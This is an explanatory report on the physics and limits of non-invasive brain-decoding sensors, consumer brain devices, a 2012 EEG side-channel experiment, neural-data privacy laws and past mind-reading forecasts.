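EEG struggles to separate neighbouring patches of the brain because the skull spreads each patch's voltage across the scalp. Suppose two patches have activity A and B, and two electrodes above them record

e₁ = 0.55 A + 0.45 B + n₁

e₂ = 0.45 A + 0.55 B + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise of typical size σ. To find out which patch is more active, a decoder has to subtract one reading from the other and multiply by ten:

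10 (e₁ − e₂) = (A − B) + 10 (n₁ − n₂)

This recovers A − B, but with a typical error of 14σ. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the error would be only 1.8σ, an eighth as large. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of repeats, so the blurred electrodes would need 64 repeats to match a single measurement with those weights.

Adding electrodes has limited benefit because neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same mixture of signals. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, a company developing a rival ultrasound device, argues that the blur in both EEG and MEG is fundamental and that even millions of sensors wouldn't remove it. This argument is weaker for MEG than for EEG because magnetic fields blur mainly with distance, so moving the sensors closer to the head makes the picture sharper.

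MEG's main problem is the background, because the Earth's field of about 60 microtesla dwarfs the brain's 100 femtotesla. A perfectly steady background would be easy to subtract, but the reading changes whenever a car or lift passes nearby, or when the sensor itself moves. If a sensor at right angles to a field B turns by a small angle θ, in radians, its reading changes by

ΔB ≈ B × θ

In the Earth's field, turning a sensor by one ten-millionth of a degree changes its reading by 100 femtotesla, which is as large as the brain signal. If shielding reduces the background to 1 nanotesla, the same change takes a turn of about 0.006 degrees, which is still much less than a nod.

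Conventional scanners deal with this by using a shielded room and a rigid helmet. Gadget Review's *Meta’s New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy* reports that one such scanner costs $2 million and weighs half a ton. Laboratories still rely on these machines. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) used a cooled scanner with 306 sensors in a shielded room to record people silently reading digits. The researchers placed each person's head as close as possible to a standard position.

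The body, rather than the equipment, limits how quickly methods that measure blood can detect brain activity. In *Functional ultrasound imaging through a human cranial window for mesoscopic mapping*, Lin, Callier and colleagues (2026) cued a volunteer to move and first detected a response 3.2 seconds later. The response peaked 6 to 9 seconds after the cue. In that time, someone listening to an audiobook would hear roughly 15 to 25 words.

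Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives a shorter delay of 1 to 2 seconds. The two figures may be compatible, because Lin and colleagues counted from the cue, which includes the volunteer's reaction time, and took an image only every 1.7 seconds. But faster imaging can't make the blood respond sooner. Alexander Huth told BBC Science Focus (*This machine can read your mind*) that the Texas decoder could follow how an idea evolves "even though the exact words get lost". A portable sensor that measures blood would lose them too.

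### MEG at room temperature

An optically pumped magnetometer (OPM) measures magnetic fields with a small cell of gas and a laser. *A Four-channel Optically Pumped Magnetometer for a Magnetoencephalography Sensor Array* (2023) explains the principle. Light makes the spins of the atoms, which act like tiny magnets, point the same way. A magnetic field turns them, and a beam passing through the gas detects how far they have turned. The rate of turning is proportional to the field:

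f = γB

For rubidium, a common choice of atom, γ is roughly 7 turns per second per nanotesla. A brain signal of 100 femtotesla would take about 24 minutes to turn the spins once, so the sensor has to detect a very small change in their direction.

In the Earth's field, the same atoms would turn about 420,000 times a second, and collisions between them would quickly destroy their alignment. The most sensitive OPMs prevent this by using a dense gas in a field close to zero, so they need shielding even if the wearer sits still. Other designs can work in stronger fields, but they are generally less sensitive and still pick up interference from traffic and electrical equipment.

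The advantage of an OPM is that it needs no liquid helium and therefore no thick insulation. Its sensing element can sit 6 mm from the scalp, according to *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers furnishes a reliable real-time access* (2024), compared with 2 to 3 cm or more for cooled sensors. If the active tissue lies 2 cm below the scalp, the distance to the sensor falls from 4 or 5 cm to 2.6 cm. By the inverse-square rule, the signal becomes

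(4 / 2.6)² ≈ 2.4 to (5 / 2.6)² ≈ 3.7

times as strong. An individual OPM is usually noisier than a cooled sensor, so the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio is smaller than this.

The improvement is still large enough to matter for decoding. Liang, Bezsudnova and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhanced neural decoding with optically pumped magnetometer MEG using multivariate pattern analysis* that OPMs decoded both pictures and words better than cooled sensors, with the clearest advantage for words. The OPMs also benefited more from fine spatial detail, as expected of sensors closer to the brain. Accuracy levelled off at around 40 sensors, so a useful helmet might not need hundreds.

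An older OPM result is less informative about language decoding, though it sounds more impressive. Csaky describes a 2021 study by Wittevrongel and colleagues in which people spelled in real time with 97.7% accuracy by looking at flickering symbols. Each symbol produced a distinctive rhythm in the visual areas of the brain, so the system could detect which one they were looking at and did not need to decode any words. EEG does about as well at this task.

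OPMs are already on the market. *Towards a 384-channel magnetoencephalography system based on optically pumped magnetometers* (2025) describes a larger system, and several of its authors work for Cerca Magnetics, a company that sells OPM equipment. According to Csaky, OPMs cost less than cooled sensors and allow the head to move. But the background magnetic field must stay very low wherever the head goes, so systems usually add coils to cancel the field that gets through the shielding.

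### Why halving the sensors doesn't remove the shielding

The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty version 2, Meta's typing decoder, performed almost as well with half the sensors. This is plausible because neighbouring sensors record overlapping signals, and most of the useful activity comes from the brain area that controls the fingers. Meta's researchers see portable sensors that work at room temperature as the path to clinical use. A decoder that needs fewer of these sensors can use a lighter, cheaper helmet.

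But the number of sensors and the need for shielding are separate problems. Each sensor *i* records

readingᵢ = brain signalᵢ + backgroundᵢ + noiseᵢ

Removing half the sensors does not reduce the background interference that each remaining sensor picks up. It can even make shielding more important, because software removes interference by comparing sensors, and fewer sensors allow fewer comparisons. A distant car affects neighbouring sensors almost equally, while a nearby patch of brain affects them differently, so subtracting one reading from another removes most of the car's interference.

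To reduce the Earth's field to the size of the brain signal just by subtracting one sensor's reading from another's, the two sensors would need to match to about one part in 600 million. In the MegNIST scanner, 204 of the 306 sensors are gradiometers, which measure the difference in field across a short distance, but the researchers still put the scanner in a shielded room.

*Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* plays down the privacy threat from the first version of Brain2Qwerty because volunteers had to sit still for long periods in a shielded room. OPMs may soon remove the need to sit still, since people can move while wearing them, but they still require the room. A hospital or an interrogation centre could build one, but an employer could hardly monitor thousands of people at their desks this way.

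### Dry and in-ear EEG

EEG needs no shielded room, and people can wear an EEG headset almost anywhere. Laboratories usually put gel under the electrodes to improve contact with the skin. Dry electrodes are quicker to put on but tend to be noisier, especially when the wearer moves. Walking shifts the electrodes, and chewing and talking produce muscle signals that can be much larger than those from the brain.

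The silent-reading study described earlier is the best evidence that a simple dry headset can detect language, but its gain was small and the decoder had the exact time each word appeared on screen. On a train, the same headset would record a noisier signal, and the decoder would have no word timings.

In-ear EEG is easier to hide and more comfortable, but its electrodes sit close together. EEG measures the voltage difference between two places, and electrodes that are close together tend to record a smaller difference. Suppose a brain response produces 5 microvolts at an electrode in the ear and 4 at another a centimetre away. The difference is 1 microvolt. If the second electrode were on the far side of the head, where the same response produced −3 microvolts, the difference would be 8.

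Yang and colleagues describe a study that recorded EEG from the scalp, around the ear and inside the ear while people attended to speech. How well decoding worked depended on where the electrodes were placed and which one served as the reference. Ear EEG can track features of the speech a person is attending to, such as its changing loudness. A device could use this to identify which of two speakers someone was following, but recovering the words is much harder.

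The best chance of improving EEG decoding is to collect far more data than any laboratory can, which companies could do if millions of people wore headsets every day. However, accuracy in the silent-reading study rose so slowly as the dataset grew that more data alone is unlikely to produce a useful decoder. More data also can't restore detail lost when the skull blurs the signal.

### Near-infrared light

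Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and skull and measures how much comes back. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) explains that blood with and without oxygen absorbs this light differently. The change in absorption at a wavelength λ is approximately

ΔA(λ) = [ε₁(λ) ΔC₁ + ε₂(λ) ΔC₂] × L

Here ΔC₁ and ΔC₂ are the changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin, ε₁ and ε₂ describe how strongly each absorbs that wavelength, and L is the distance the light travels through the tissue. Measuring at two wavelengths gives two equations, enough to solve for both changes.

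The equipment fits in a cap, needs no magnetic shielding and tolerates some movement. But the light scatters widely, reaches only the outer part of the brain, and has to pass through hair and scalp, where changes in blood flow also affect the signal. To correct for this, researchers place some detectors so close to the light source that they record almost only the scalp, then subtract that signal from the others.

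High-density versions use many overlapping light paths to build a more detailed image. Yang and colleagues list one system whose nearest light sources and detectors were 13 mm apart. Researchers have used this method to map silent reading and to identify which segment of a recording or film a person was experiencing. Like the MEG method that matched brain signals to known sounds, the decoder chose from a list of segments and did not transcribe anything.

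Posso-Murillo, Palladino and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the meaning of single words in *Towards Semantic Reconstruction of Individual Words from fNIRS Using CLIP Loss*. They trained a decoder on three datasets with the same kind of contrastive learning that Meta used for heard speech, and it gave more consistent results than a decoder trained to minimise squared error. They recommend testing it on larger datasets. In all three datasets they used, people saw a picture while they heard its name, so the decoder might have detected a response to the picture of a dog rather than to the word "dog".

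Decoding continuous language would be a more convincing test. The Texas researchers told BBC Science Focus that they hoped to try their method with fNIRS. This is sensible because their fMRI decoder already works with slow changes in blood oxygen, which fNIRS also measures, and is designed to recover the gist. If it worked, fNIRS could reveal what someone was listening to or thinking about long before any wearable device could transcribe the words.

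### Can ultrasound get through the skull?

Functional ultrasound sends pulses of sound into the brain and measures the echoes from moving blood cells. It can show blood vessels in much finer detail than an ordinary fMRI scan, but the skull blocks about 90% of the signal, according to Zhang's ultrasound review. An echo has to cross the skull twice, so if 90% is lost on each crossing, only about 1% of the energy would get back out.

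The best ultrasound decoding results in people come from one person whose skull contained a plastic implant that lets ultrasound through. Lin and colleagues identified which of four body parts the person was moving with more than 95% accuracy, and which of five fingers with more than 75% accuracy. When they trained the decoder on one day and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 70–72% for body parts and 40–45% for fingers. The probe was small, about 12 by 51 by 30 mm, but a cable connected it to equipment the size of a desktop computer.

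*Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull* (Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in brain blood volume through the intact skulls of 13 healthy adults, without injecting anything to strengthen the echoes. Lin and colleagues' statement that functional ultrasound can't currently image through the skull is therefore no longer entirely true. The researchers stabilised each person's head and used specially coded pulses to make the signal easier to detect. Participants alternated between breathing normally and holding their breath, which changes blood flow across much of the brain. The response to a particular word would be much smaller and more local.

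Companies are betting that they can overcome the remaining difficulties, although neither of the two examples here is a decoding result. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed 3D image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull with the help of microbubbles in the blood. The image shows anatomy rather than thought. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound without surgery, and will license chips from the ultrasound company Butterfly Network.

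Another approach is to change the skull itself. *Acoustic Transparency Enabling Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through Mouse and Human Skulls* describes a chemical treatment that let 94% of ultrasound pass through the skull. The researchers used it to image brain activity in mice but tested it on human skull only outside the body.

A related method has gone further in living people. In *Photoacoustic imaging of human brain function through intact adult skulls*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sent light into the head and recorded the ultrasound that haemoglobin gives off when it absorbs the light. The sound crosses the skull only once, on its way out. In their November preprint, they located the brain's responses to movement in healthy adults and distinguished between different movement tasks. The active areas matched those found with a 7-tesla fMRI scanner.

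This is strong evidence that brain activity can be imaged in detail through an intact skull. But the system used a dome of 3,072 ultrasound sensors and had to stabilise each person's head, so it is closer to a compact scanner than a headset. Although it took 20 images a second, the blood response it measured lasts several seconds, so if it can decode language at all, it will probably recover meaning more easily than exact words.

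### Could someone read a brain from a distance?

No known physical method makes this practical. By the inverse-square rule, the brain's magnetic field is 625 times weaker at one metre than at 4 cm. Suppose a single recording at 4 cm was just clear enough to use. To get an equally clear signal at one metre, an observer would have to average

625² ≈ 390,000 repeats

At one repeat per second, this would take four and a half days. At three metres it would take a year. An array of 100 sensors with independent noise could reduce that to less than four days, but the person would still have to sit in the same place and have the same thought over 300,000 times. Even this assumes no outside interference.

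Other signals are no easier to collect. EEG electrodes have to touch the skin or sit very close to it. About 99.9% of the energy in ultrasound travelling through air bounces off the skin, which is why doctors use gel. An observer could shine near-infrared light at someone's head from across a room, but would have to pick out the tiny amount returning from the brain from among the much larger amount reflected by hair and skin.

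Yang and colleagues' survey compares eight ways of recording brain activity for language decoding, all of which require equipment inside, on or close around the head. The survey contains no credible demonstration of decoding language from across a room.

Covert recording is easier if the person is wearing the sensor, because only its real purpose has to be hidden. For example, someone might wear headphones containing EEG electrodes, believing that the electrodes only measure tiredness.

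### Which sensor is most likely to succeed?

OPMs are the best candidate for decoding exact words outside a scanner because they are the only portable option that combines the speed of MEG with evidence of better word decoding than a cooled scanner. fNIRS is a serious alternative for recovering only the gist, since it already works in ordinary rooms.

| Sensor | Most relevant result so far | Main obstacle outside the laboratory |
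|---|---|---|
| OPM | Decodes words better than cooled MEG | Needs a shielded room |
| Dry EEG | Small gain in identifying silently read words | Blurred signal, muscle noise |
| fNIRS | Some information about single words, heard with pictures | Slow response, shallow reach |
| Ultrasound through the intact skull | Detects breath-holding | Weak signal, no decoding yet |
| Photoacoustic imaging | Distinguishes movement tasks | Large sensor array, stabilised head |

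A typing experiment could test whether OPMs are ready to leave the laboratory. Volunteers would wear an OPM helmet and EEG electrodes at the same time and type new sentences, first in a shielded room and then in an ordinary office, where they could move their heads freely. The most useful score would be the character error rate before a language model corrects the text. Brain2Qwerty version 2 reached 28% on this measure with a cooled scanner. If the OPMs came close to that in the shielded room but did no better than EEG in the office, the need for shielding would still be the main obstacle. If they clearly beat EEG in the office too, accurate decoding would no longer depend on the laboratory.

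The experiment would need an unusual control for head movement. Typing shakes the head slightly, and in an unshielded room each shake changes an OPM's reading, so a decoder might learn to recognise keystrokes from head movements rather than brain activity. To rule this out, researchers could train a second decoder on head-tracking data alone and check that it did much worse. They would then need to repeat the test with heard speech, where there are no finger movements to help and words are still hard to recover even with the best cooled scanners.

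## What do consumer brain devices already reveal, and what limits their use?

A headset that anyone can buy gives a rough idea of whether its wearer is tired or concentrating. In one experiment, such a headset also helped researchers guess people's month of birth. Neither result requires a decoder for words or pictures. For now, though, an employer can learn more from workers' keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate than from their brain data, according to Nita Farahany of Duke University in LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*

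Six US states have passed laws on brain data since 2024, but most of them let companies collect it if the user consents. Few laws anywhere restrict what a company may infer from a recording.

### Tiredness, focus and health

Companies already sell headsets that turn EEG recordings into live scores for states such as focus, tiredness and anxiety, as Scientific American reports. The software usually measures the strength of the brain's rhythms. One common index is

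engagement = β / (α + θ)

Here β is the power of fast rhythms (roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second), α that of medium ones (8 to 12) and θ that of slow ones (4 to 7). Slower rhythms tend to strengthen as people get drowsy. If β is 4, α is 5 and θ is 3, the index is 0.5. If α then rises to 9 and θ to 7, the index falls to 0.25.

These rhythms change in similar ways in most people, so the program needs little or no calibration. But muscles in the forehead and jaw also produce fast activity, so someone clenching their teeth can appear to be concentrating. Alertness scores are easier to check than anxiety scores, because researchers can compare an alertness score with how quickly a driver reacts but can usually check an anxiety score only against what the wearer reports. A precise-looking focus score, such as 73 out of 100, means little unless the company has tested the scoring on new people in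 the conditions where they will wear the headset.

LAist reports that brain data can also be used to detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. But a measure that differs between groups on average can still diagnose individuals poorly, and an employer or insurer might act on the result anyway. Suppose some EEG measure is half a standard deviation higher, on average, in people with depression. A large study would easily find that difference, but if half the people tested had depression, the best cut-off would classify only 60% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

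### The 2012 headset experiment

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a malicious app could use a gaming headset to extract private facts. The attack was realistic because headset makers ran app stores whose apps could read the raw EEG and control what appeared on the screen.

The researchers put a 14-electrode Emotiv headset on 28 computer science students. For calibration, each student counted how often a particular digit appeared in a stream of digits, and the program learned to detect the P300, the same rise in voltage that forensic recognition tests use. The program then flashed the possible answers to a private question in random order for about 90 seconds. After each flash *i*, it calculated a score *sᵢ* for how much the EEG looked like recognition, and it added up the scores for each answer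 *k*:

vote(k) = Σ sᵢ, over every flash of answer k

The answer with the most votes was the program's first guess.

| Private fact | Possible answers | Correct by chance | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of a PIN | 10 | 10% | About 20% |
| A face the student knew | 11 | 9% | About 20% |
| Month of birth | 12 | 8% | Almost 60% |

The first guess was also right about 30% of the time for the area where a student lived, and 20 to 30% of the time for their bank, using pictures of cash machines and debit cards.

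The ranking is useful even when the first guess is wrong, so Martinovic and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty remained. If *pₖ* is how often the right answer came in position *k* of a ranking of *K* answers, the proportion of the uncertainty removed is

r = 1 − H / log₂ K, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The best program removed 43% of the uncertainty about the month of birth, reducing it from 3.58 bits to 2.04. This is equivalent to narrowing 12 equally likely months to about four. For most of the other facts, it removed 10 to 20%. A 15% reduction is equivalent to narrowing ten equally likely digits to about seven.

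The smallest of these reductions may be due to chance. With 28 people and ten possible answers, a program that guessed at random would appear to remove about 8% of the uncertainty, because in a small sample some positions come up more often than others by luck. This matters most for the attempt to calibrate a program secretly. The researchers showed students a photograph of Barack Obama among strangers and assumed they would recognise him, instead of asking them to count. That program and a similar one with open calibration removed only 7 to 18% of the uncertainty.

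The students also helped more than a real victim would. They tried to sit still, and in the location test, they counted how often the area where they lived lit up. In the birth-month test, they first read an on-screen question about when they were born, so they probably had the answer in mind. The experiment used made-up PINs, and the "known" face was Obama's for everyone.

In one test, the researchers flashed bank logos but couldn't tell which bank a student used, because the students recognised all of them. The P300 can show that something is familiar or important, but not why.

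*Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, a later paper by Lange, Massart and colleagues, revisited the PIN experiment and confirmed that an attacker could recover part of a PIN but would find it hard to recover all of it. A rough calculation shows why. A program that was right 20% of the time on each digit independently would get all four right 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time, or once in 625 attempts. That is 16 times better than guessing but of little use at a cash machine that keeps the card after three mistakes.

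### Wristbands read muscles

Some devices sold as neurotechnology don't record the brain. Meta's Neural Band, which works with smart glasses, sits on the wrist and detects electrical activity in the muscles that move the hand. Such a wristband could reveal what its wearer is typing or writing, but it can't detect a thought that doesn't activate those muscles.

The Emotiv headset recorded muscle activity as well as brain activity. It had more electrodes at the front of the head, which is a poor place to measure the P300 but a good place to detect facial expressions. According to Martinovic and colleagues, facial expressions are more reliable than brain signals for controlling games.

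The difference between brain and muscle signals can decide whether a law applies. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, points out that many legal definitions of neural data cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). The nerves that control the hand belong to the peripheral nervous system, so wristband data can fall outside these definitions.

### Who collects brain data?

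The number of companies selling neurotechnology to consumers grew from 41 in 2014 to 153 in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril*. More than a third sell wellness products, for example to improve sleep or reduce stress. Scientific American puts the number of users at "many thousands" but notes that accurate figures are hard to find. One large company could quickly increase that number. In 2023 Apple patented a design for EEG sensors in its AirPods earphones, although a patent doesn't mean a product will follow.

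Employers mostly use brain-sensing technology to detect fatigue. LAist describes SmartCap headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. It also describes an electric power company in China that has reportedly sent workers home after sensors in their hats gave a warning. Office uses are more experimental. According to Emotiv, the software company SAP has used Emotiv's technology to personalise training, Dell has used it to schedule breaks, and the property company JLL has used it to study office layouts. Emotiv says it opposes covert or coercive monitoring of workers.

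Alexander Kies, who studies workplace neurotechnology at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and then use the same data for management decisions. This wouldn't require a different headset. An employer could use a record of a driver's drowsiness to prevent a crash, then hold it against the driver at a pay review.

Schools have tried monitoring too. In 2019 a primary school in eastern China suspended a trial of headbands that scored pupils' attention, after a public outcry.

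Device makers have given themselves broad rights over the recordings. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), a report for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for regulation, reviewed the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. The Neurorights Foundation (2024) reports that 29 of the 30 take ownership of all the neural data from their devices, and that 20 keep the right to share or sell it. These figures don't show how often companies sell brain data or whether data brokers buy it.

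Some neurotechnology companies have yet to choose a business model. Farahany told CalMatters, which first published the LAist story, that their employees describe a choice between charging subscriptions, selling expensive devices, and selling cheap devices and making money from the data. The last option would give a company the strongest reason to keep everything it records.

### What could a future decoder do with old recordings?

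Storage costs won't stop anyone from keeping recordings from these devices. A headset that reads each of its 14 electrodes 128 times a second produces 1,792 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, eight hours of recording a day for a year comes to about 38 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

As decoders improve, some kinds of information in these recordings will keep their value longer than others. Someone's opinion of a colleague in 2026 may not matter to anyone ten years later, but an early sign of a brain disease could matter more to an insurer then than it does now. A United Nations report from October 2026 warns that recordings from a gaming headset could one day become evidence in court against the person who wore it, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026).

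Removing names from the recordings may not protect people for long. Martinovic and colleagues cite studies that identified people by their EEG. Someone with a company's "anonymous" recording and a similar one that a clinic holds under a patient's name could link the two. How well this works outside the laboratory depends on whether the recordings come from different days, because within a single session a program may recognise how the headset sat on someone's head rather than anything lasting about their brain.

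Old recordings can also turn out to be useless. The most certain way, short of deletion, is for the company to keep only its scores. A focus score from 0 to 100, saved once a minute, contains at most

log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits a minute

Picking one word from a vocabulary of 125,000 can take about 17 bits, and people speak well over 100 words a minute. No future decoder could recover a conversation from the scores consumer brain devices produce, because they contain too little information, but the scores could still reveal someone's sleep problems or working habits.

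Raw recordings are also less useful without a log of what was on the wearer's screen, because an observer couldn't tell which picture had produced a P300. Inferring tiredness or illness doesn't require such a log.

### What does the law restrict?

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets and brought the case. The ruling shows that a user can get recordings erased, but it did not ban the headset. Yuste (2025) reports in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* that the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has also amended its constitution.

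Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data in 2024, and California followed within months. Connecticut and Montana joined them in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware has since become the sixth. The laws differ a great deal. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains that Montana often requires separate consent for each purpose and each company that receives the data. In California, people must opt out to stop a company from selling their neural data. Vermont's law is mainly a statement of rights.

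In 2026, California's legislature voted to ban the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He said a "categorical ban" was "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer a worker's emotional state, with penalties of up to $500 per violation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) explains. The law's definition of neural data includes data from the peripheral nervous system, so it covers wristbands.

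Accounts of the law differ on whether employers may still collect neural data for safety. LAist described such an exception while the bill was before the legislature. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the final text as allowing surveillance tools for safety only if they don't do anything the law prohibits. This matters because detecting fatigue is the most common reason for putting a headset on a worker. If LAist's account still holds, employers could still require California's truck drivers to wear one.

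The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would require the commission to review how the law should protect neural data, but Congress has not passed it.

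The European Union has no separate law on brain data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing any personal data and has stricter rules for health data. Its AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But the act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The ban would therefore stop an employer in Paris from using a headset to detect workers' frustration, but not their tiredness.

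UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using brain data to monitor productivity, but it does not bind governments or companies.

The table shows what each measure does at the three points where a rule could apply.

| Measure | Collection | Inference | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
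| Chile's constitution | Protects brain data; a court has ordered deletion | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Colorado, Connecticut and Montana | Consent | Mostly through consent to each use | Consent |
| California's privacy law | No consent needed | Users can limit some uses | Users can opt out |
| California's AB 1883, from 2027 | Employers' AI tools may not collect it | Employers' AI tools may not infer emotions | Not covered |
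| Delaware, from 2027 | Consent | Some inferences count as sensitive data | Banned unless strictly necessary for the service |
| Vermont | General right to neural privacy | General right to neural privacy | General right to neural privacy |
| MIND Act (proposed) | Study only | Study only | Study only |
| EU rules | Legal basis needed | Emotion inference banned at work and in schools, with exceptions | Legal basis needed |
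| UNESCO recommendation | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

Delaware's law does the most to regulate inferences. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, an inference from other data counts as sensitive if a company uses it "to reveal or identify" something in a sensitive category. A company that inferred a customer's health condition from focus scores could therefore need consent, even if the scores themselves were not sensitive.

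### Should brain data have special rules?

Yuste argues that governments should protect brain data now, before companies pass what they learn to employers, insurers or blackmailers. Adding neural data to an existing list of sensitive data is quick, because lawmakers don't have to rewrite their privacy laws or agree on what the technology will do. But Yuste overstates the supporting evidence by writing that several studies, including one by Meta, have shown "effective language decoding with EEG caps", since Meta's typing decoder got about two-thirds of characters wrong with EEG.

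Solove thinks such laws are necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about people's minds from other data. For example, AB 1883's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, according to HR Dive, so an employer that estimated a worker's concentration from typing speed would not be collecting neural data. The law's separate ban on inferring emotions avoids this weakness because it applies whether the tool uses a headset, a camera or a keyboard.

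Some researchers worry instead that rules for brain data will cover too much. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an opinion article in The Transmitter, argues that laws should regulate harmful uses, so that basic researchers can still gather, share and reuse recordings. Such a law could stop an insurer from using an EEG to set premiums without making it harder for a laboratory to publish the same EEG for others to study.

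For the inferences that companies can make today, the case for regulating use is stronger. A worker who loses a job because software detected depression suffers the same harm whether the evidence came from a headset or from messages to colleagues, and the messages are probably more revealing currently.

Stored recordings are the best argument for some special rules. A ban on harmful uses depends on someone noticing them, and it leaves the recordings in place for a future owner, government or thief who may ignore the ban. A narrow rule could require consumer companies to delete raw signals once they have calculated the scores, unless the user chooses to keep them. Laboratories would be exempt, and the headset would still work.

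## When could each kind of threat arrive?

Companies already sell headsets that roughly estimate tiredness, so stage 1 has arrived in a crude form. Accurate decoding of typed sentences in a laboratory could follow in the early 2030s, and decoding of silent sentences from willing volunteers in the late 2030s. Mass surveillance of inner speech has about a 5% chance of arriving by 2045, mainly because it needs a wearable sensor that nobody has built.

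Any such dates deserve suspicion, because people have been predicting mind-reading machines for years and have mostly been wrong.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2009 a television interviewer asked Marcel Just, a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whether a machine would ever read a complex thought such as "I hate so-and-so". He expected one to do so within five years, according to CBS News' *How Technology May Soon "Read" Your Mind* (2009). The programme also showed why he was confident. A computer used fMRI to identify ten objects, including a knife and a hammer, that a producer who had never had a brain scan was thinking about, although it chose from a fixed list. Seventeen years later, the best fMRI decoders recover only some of the meaning of a story that a volunteer has rehearsed.

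IBM made a similar forecast in December 2011, in its yearly list of technologies to expect within five years. *IBM ‘5 in 5’ predicts no more passwords, mind-reading smartphones* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes the cautious version, that early applications would appear in gaming and elsewhere. This came true, but it was a safe prediction because toy makers were already selling simple versions. Brown (2011), who worked on emerging technologies at IBM, went further and imagined a baseball cap with dry sensors that people would wear all the time by 2017. If the wearer wondered about the traffic, the answer would pop up. Brown was inspired by a paralysed colleague who had learned to move a cube on a screen after eight seconds of training with an Emotiv headset.

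Facebook made the most expensive of the failed forecasts. In April 2017 Regina Dugan, who ran one of its research units, said the company aimed to let people type 100 words a minute from brain signals, without an implant, within "a few years' time" (IoT World Today, *Facebook Envisions Using Brain Waves to Type Words*, 2017). People with implants could then type eight words a minute (Fortune, 2017), so Facebook was aiming for about twelve times that speed without one. Stephen Boppart, an optical imaging specialist, was doubtful at the time, and told Scientific American that nobody had really shown that people could learn to produce a distinct pattern of thought for each word (*Facebook Launches "Moon Shot" Effort to Decode Speech Direct from the Brain*).

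Two years later, Facebook still called the goal achievable (Abril, 2019, *Facebook Is Working on Sci-Fi Tech That Would Let Users Type*). In July 2021, Facebook announced in *BCI milestone* (2021) that it was "no longer pursuing" a silent speech interface and would work on wristbands that read muscle signals. Its prototype had used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen, which changes far too slowly to follow 100 words a minute. Gizmodo reported that Mark Chevillet, who had worked on the project, said such a device for consumers was "still a very long way" off. The project's clearest success came from an implant, which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used with funding from Facebook to enable a paralysed man to answer simple questions by trying to speak.

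| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcel Just: a machine reads complex thoughts | 2009 | 2014 | Wrong |
| IBM: early applications in gaming and other fields | 2011 | 2016 | Right |
| Brown: a cap worn all day answers unspoken questions | 2011 | 2017 | Wrong |
| Facebook: 100 words a minute without an implant | 2017 | "A few years" | Wrong |
| Manifold traders: 9% chance that a method reads thoughts very reliably | September 2025 | End of 2025 | No method did |
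| Facebook: typing from the brain may be "accepted as a given" | 2019 | 2029 | Not yet due |

The traders bet play money on Manifold's *Will there be a very reliable way of reading human thoughts*. A method that could consistently guess which number from 1 to 100 someone was thinking of would have been strong evidence for a yes. The last forecast in the table comes from a Facebook blog post that UploadVR quotes.

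Just and Brown had both seen a computer choose correctly from a few options and assumed that computers would soon decode open-ended thought. Identifying one object out of ten takes 3.3 bits of information, while identifying one word from a large vocabulary can take 17, and a thought may contain many words. Cautious forecasts have done better. A neuroscientist featured by the World Economic Forum (2015) said that reading and translating thoughts was "a long way off". That has held up, but it gave no date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

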